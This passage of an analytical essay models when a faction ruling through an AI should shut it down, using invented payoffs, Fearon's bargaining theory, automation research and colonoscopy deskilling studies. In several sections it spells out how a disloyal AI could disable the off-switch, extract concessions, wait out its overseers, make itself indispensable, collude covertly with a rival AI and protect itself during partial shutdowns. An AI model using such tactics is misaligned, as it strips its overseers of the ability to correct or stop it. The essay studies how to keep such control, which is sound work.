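Invented figures can illustrate how much the faction could lose by trying to switch off the AI. In this example, the faction's position is worth 100 points if it leaves the AI on and the AI stays loyal, and 0 if the AI betrays it. A successful shutdown leaves the faction with 20 points, because it survives but loses most of its power. A failed shutdown leaves it with 0.

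If the chance of betrayal is b, leaving the AI on is worth 100 × (1 − b) on average. A shutdown with an 80% chance of success is worth 0.8 × 20, or 16. So the faction gains by shutting the AI down only if it thinks betrayal is more than 84% likely.

| Situation | Chance that the shutdown works | Points left if it works | Average value of shutting down | Chance of betrayal above which the faction should shut down |
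|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does nearly everything | 80% | 20 | 16 | 84% |
| Human staff can run the essentials | 80% | 60 | 48 | 52% |
| The AI does nearly everything and the switch is unreliable | 30% | 20 | 6 | 94% |

Staff who can run the country matter more here than a better switch. Even a perfect switch would lower the first threshold only from 84% to 80%, while the staff lower it to 52%. (The model is slightly unfair to the shutdown, since a loyal AI presumably wouldn't resist. If a loyal AI always allowed it, the first threshold would be 83%.)

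A faction would need very strong evidence to become 84% sure of betrayal. If the twelve initially think betrayal is 10% likely, they need a warning sign about 47 times as likely to come from a disloyal AI as from a loyal one. A sign about ten times as likely would be enough to make them 52% sure. An unexplained transfer of data might be that suspicious, but loyal systems make mistakes too, and a disloyal one would try not to leave such signs.

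The AI can also exploit the leader's position without openly betraying him. Suppose it asks for control of the treasury, which would lose the faction 10 points. The leader can agree and keep 90, or shut the AI down and keep an average of 16. If each later request also takes 10 points, then on these figures he should agree to the first eight, which leave him with 20, and refuse the ninth. A leader whose staff could preserve 60 points would refuse the sixth. Both counts optimistically assume that his concessions don't weaken his ability to shut the AI down.

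A more believable threat to shut the AI down gives it more reason to disable the switch before the leader can use it, so a leader who convinces the AI that he is serious needs a switch it can't reach.

### Putting off an expensive decision

The leader might wait until long after these figures favor a shutdown. The Second Thoughts blog post *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* collects cases in which officials were warned and still didn't act in time. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died. The mayor of New Orleans put off a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived. More than 70,000 people couldn't get out, and hundreds died. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it would have delayed the mission. By the time the storm was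 clearly becoming a hurricane, it was too late to move the rocket.

In each case, officials had a defensible reason to wait for one more forecast or engineering analysis. When officials do stop in time, no disaster occurs to prove that stopping was necessary. These cases all ended badly, and a fair count would also include the launches that officials canceled in time and the evacuations they ordered in time.

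The post's main example is OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board could fire him but couldn't keep him out. A faction's ministers might similarly press the leader to turn the AI back on after two days without pay or police. One reader of the post objects that the board lost because it never gave a good reason. If so, the leader would need evidence he could show to other people in order to keep the AI off.

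Second Thoughts predicts that a company would resist a shutdown partly because its shareholders and customers would bear the losses while everyone on Earth shared the benefit. This applies less to the twelve, who would be among the first victims if the AI betrayed them. Dictators have also done themselves great damage when they felt personally threatened, as Stalin did when he purged his marshals. The faction's leader might therefore shut down an AI sooner than a company board would, though fear could also make him shut down a loyal one.

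### How the faction comes to need the AI

In the first months after the coup, the regime would probably be in the table's second row, where people can still run the essentials. It could then slide into the first row without anyone deciding to make that change.

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained much of the process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate the routine work and leave people to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be able to run it well. The first people to supervise an automated plant can rely on what they learned by running it by hand, but their successors never get that experience.

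Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge describes people arriving 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An official who suddenly had to run a ministry without the AI would have months of its decisions to catch up on and could not ask it to explain them.

She thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer where stopping was simple and did little harm. An aircraft in flight is different, because somebody has to keep it stable. A government is more like the aircraft, since people still need water, wages and police while the new arrangements take shape.

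Recent evidence about fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń et al. (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot these growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

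Rogelberg (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. Sánchez treats the drop as a signal from a single before-and-after study, which can't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

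A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 29.7% of procedures before they had AI and 30.0% after they stopped using it. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

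The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their procedures when the researchers measured how well they did without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and their final procedures came on average four to six months after the ones with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Recovering those skills would help the faction if it survived the first few months without AI, but it would need its people's skills as soon as it switched the AI off.

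The doctors had also kept doing colonoscopies throughout, with the AI only pointing out growths. Officials in a ministry that the AI runs would get no such practice, so I would expect them to lose more skill than the doctors did, though neither study measured anything like this.

Losing the officials who can run the payroll by hand would be worse. If a tenth of them leave each year and nobody replaces them, 59% are left after five years and 35% after ten. If the faction abolishes their posts, none are left, and rehiring them won't help much if the ministry has scrapped the old software and paper files. Each cut saves money immediately but does harm only if the faction shuts the AI down, which may never happen. An AI partner could deliberately make itself indispensable just by recommending sensible savings.

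### Acting early and waiting

If the faction's leverage is shrinking, it has a reason to use the switch while it still can. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, explains how this sort of situation can lead to a war that neither side wants. War harms both sides, so there should be some deal that both prefer to fighting. But a side that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep the deal once it has the strength to demand more. The declining side may then attack first, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it expects a peace that it would hate. For the faction's leader, that peace might mean spending the rest of his life as a figurehead.

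This example reuses the invented points but counts them per year over ten years, and in this example the faction knows that its AI is disloyal. A shutdown has an 80% chance of working this year and a 30% chance from next year on.

- If the faction shuts down now, it gets 16 points a year, or 160 in total.
- If it waits, the AI can give it at most 100 points this year. From next year the AI needs to leave it only 6 points a year, because a shutdown would then be worth no more than that. The total is 100 + 9 × 6, or 154.

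The faction does slightly better by acting now. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the faction 50 points a year for good, but next year the AI would have no reason to honor it. If the chance of success fell only to 60%, waiting would be worth 208 points and the faction should wait. Avoiding a small loss of leverage doesn't justify a ruinous shutdown, which matches Fearon's finding that the expected decline has to be large compared with the losses from fighting.

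Fearon assumes that each side knows what the other wants, but the twelve don't know what their AI wants. A loyal AI would be worth 1,000 points over the ten years, so they would have to be more than 99% sure it was disloyal before an immediate shutdown made sense. If they had staff who could preserve 60 points a year, being about 70% sure would be enough. Greater dependence on the AI therefore makes a faction less likely to act in time.

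The AI, by contrast, has an incentive to wait, because its chance of defeating a shutdown rises from 20% to 70% if it does nothing. Simon Goldstein's 2025 philosophy paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI. He expects AI systems to keep gaining strength through more computing power, sudden new abilities and self-improvement. A patient AI would cause no trouble in the meantime. In his interview with Patel, Shulman says some AIs might move early anyway, because a newer generation could replace them or someone could uncover their plans while they waited. A faction that announced a replacement for its partner would give it a reason to act before the replacement arrived.

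A large advantage from surprise makes peace harder to keep. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. Suppose the faction wins 80% of the time if it strikes first and 10% if the AI does. By Fearon's formula, peace is stable only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting are at least 70% of the value of what is at stake. A shutdown that wrecked most of the government might well cause losses that large. The faction's dependence on the AI, which weakens its threat to shut the AI down, would then also help keep the peace.

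The off-switch is especially hard to bargain over because whichever side concedes on it is weaker in every later dispute. Goldstein makes this point about an AI that agrees to have an off-switch, but it also applies to a faction that agrees to remove one. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because it didn't trust him to stop there, and the two countries went to war. Powell (2006) traces such disputes, along with preventive wars and surprise attacks, to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Letting the AI replace the last technician at the generators, a seemingly minor staffing change, could cut the chance of a successful shutdown from 80% to 30%.

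The AI may be safer if it gains power in small steps. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argued that rational opponents can often avoid war by bargaining if power shifts continuously. The faction could therefore become irrelevant gradually, without a fight. If the AI took over one post a month, the faction might never prefer fighting to giving up one more.

Either side could also misjudge its chances. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't explain its confidence without revealing its plans. An AI that had found a way around the breakers would have the same problem, because the faction could repair the flaw once it knew. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, since many will assume that an AI will always be docile.

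Fearon mentions one way out, which is for the side that is gaining strength to give some of it away. European powers that won territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason. An AI might likewise offer to let people keep running the generators. The faction should accept such an offer whatever the AI's motives, provided its own people can check that they really have control.

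### Threatening less than a full shutdown

The leader could threaten something short of destroying his own government, such as throttling the chips or stopping one of the three sites for a day. If the faction would lose 2 points by doing this and the AI was asking for something worth 10, the threat would be credible. If the AI still refused, he could repeat the stoppage the next day or add a second site.

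The government can keep working with one site off only if the other two can handle everything essential. This requires about 100,000 spare chips, which would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. The AI would probably propose using them for something else.

A limited shutdown also does limited harm to the AI, which might accept a day at two-thirds capacity in return for the treasury. The AI would probably decide which work to drop, and it could protect its own planning and cut police cover in the capital, so that the shutdown mainly hurt the twelve. To prevent that, they would need to set the priorities themselves, on equipment the AI doesn't run. A limited shutdown would also show the AI who carries out shutdowns and how, which it could use to prepare for a larger one.

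### Keeping a replacement ready

A second AI could take over some of the work. Second Thoughts recommends against relying too much on a single AI design. In ordinary times, competition would also make the partner easier to bargain with. If a second AI raised the value left after a shutdown from 20 points to 70, the faction should shut the partner down once it thought betrayal more than 44% likely.

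The rival AI would need its own chips, building and staff. Giving it one of the three sites would take away a third of the partner's compute. The rival would also need regular work, since an AI that had never run the pension system might run it badly on the first day.

But two systems can fail together. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) describes three competing companies' chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, all going down on the same day because they shared cloud infrastructure. The rival might also cooperate with the partner, as AIs do in Karnofsky's scenario, and Shulman thinks they could communicate through references that people wouldn't notice. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival is useless when the faction needs it, leaving only the original 20 points. The threshold then rises from 44% to 56%, which is slightly worse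 than having reliable human staff. Buying the two systems from unrelated developers would help, but a rival with its own aims might wait for the partner's removal and then make the same demands.

The older solution is a human force that could keep control while the robots were off. A country of 20 million might normally have about 60,000 police. The faction couldn't replace them all, but 5,000 soldiers could perhaps hold the capital, the broadcasters and the data centers. At $40,000 each per year, including equipment, they would cost $200 million a year. They would need radios, vehicles and pay that didn't depend on the AI, and a way to deal with any robots still following old orders.

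This force would also be a danger to the faction. Once the robots stopped, its commander would lead the strongest army in the country and might decide that he didn't need the twelve. They could choose sixty guards from people they knew, but not 5,000 soldiers. One attraction of using AI was not having to depend on soldiers, and a leader who fears his generals more than his AI would probably keep the force too small to be useful.

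### Practicing the shutdown

Bainbridge suggests letting plant operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that isn't possible. Similarly, a ministry could handle a tenth of its cases without AI every week. Its officials would keep their skills and find out which files and passwords they were missing.

Second Thoughts also recommends rehearsing the shutdown itself. A full-day drill every three months would take up 1.1% of the year. The drills would show the AI that the leader was willing to switch it off. They would also get the public used to shutdowns, so a real one wouldn't immediately look like the end of the regime.

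A drill, like the leader's monthly test of his button, is weak evidence that the switch would work against an AI that resisted. It is better evidence about the staff, because it shows whether they can run the country without the AI for 24 hours. It is weaker evidence of how they would manage in the third week, when they are exhausted and supplies run short. Bainbridge warns that simulators have a similar limit, because they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of.

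Drills would also be hardest to justify when everything was going well. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. After five years without trouble, the leader would have to keep paying thousands of people to practice work that the AI did better. He would also have to go without his robot police for four days a year, on dates his enemies could learn.
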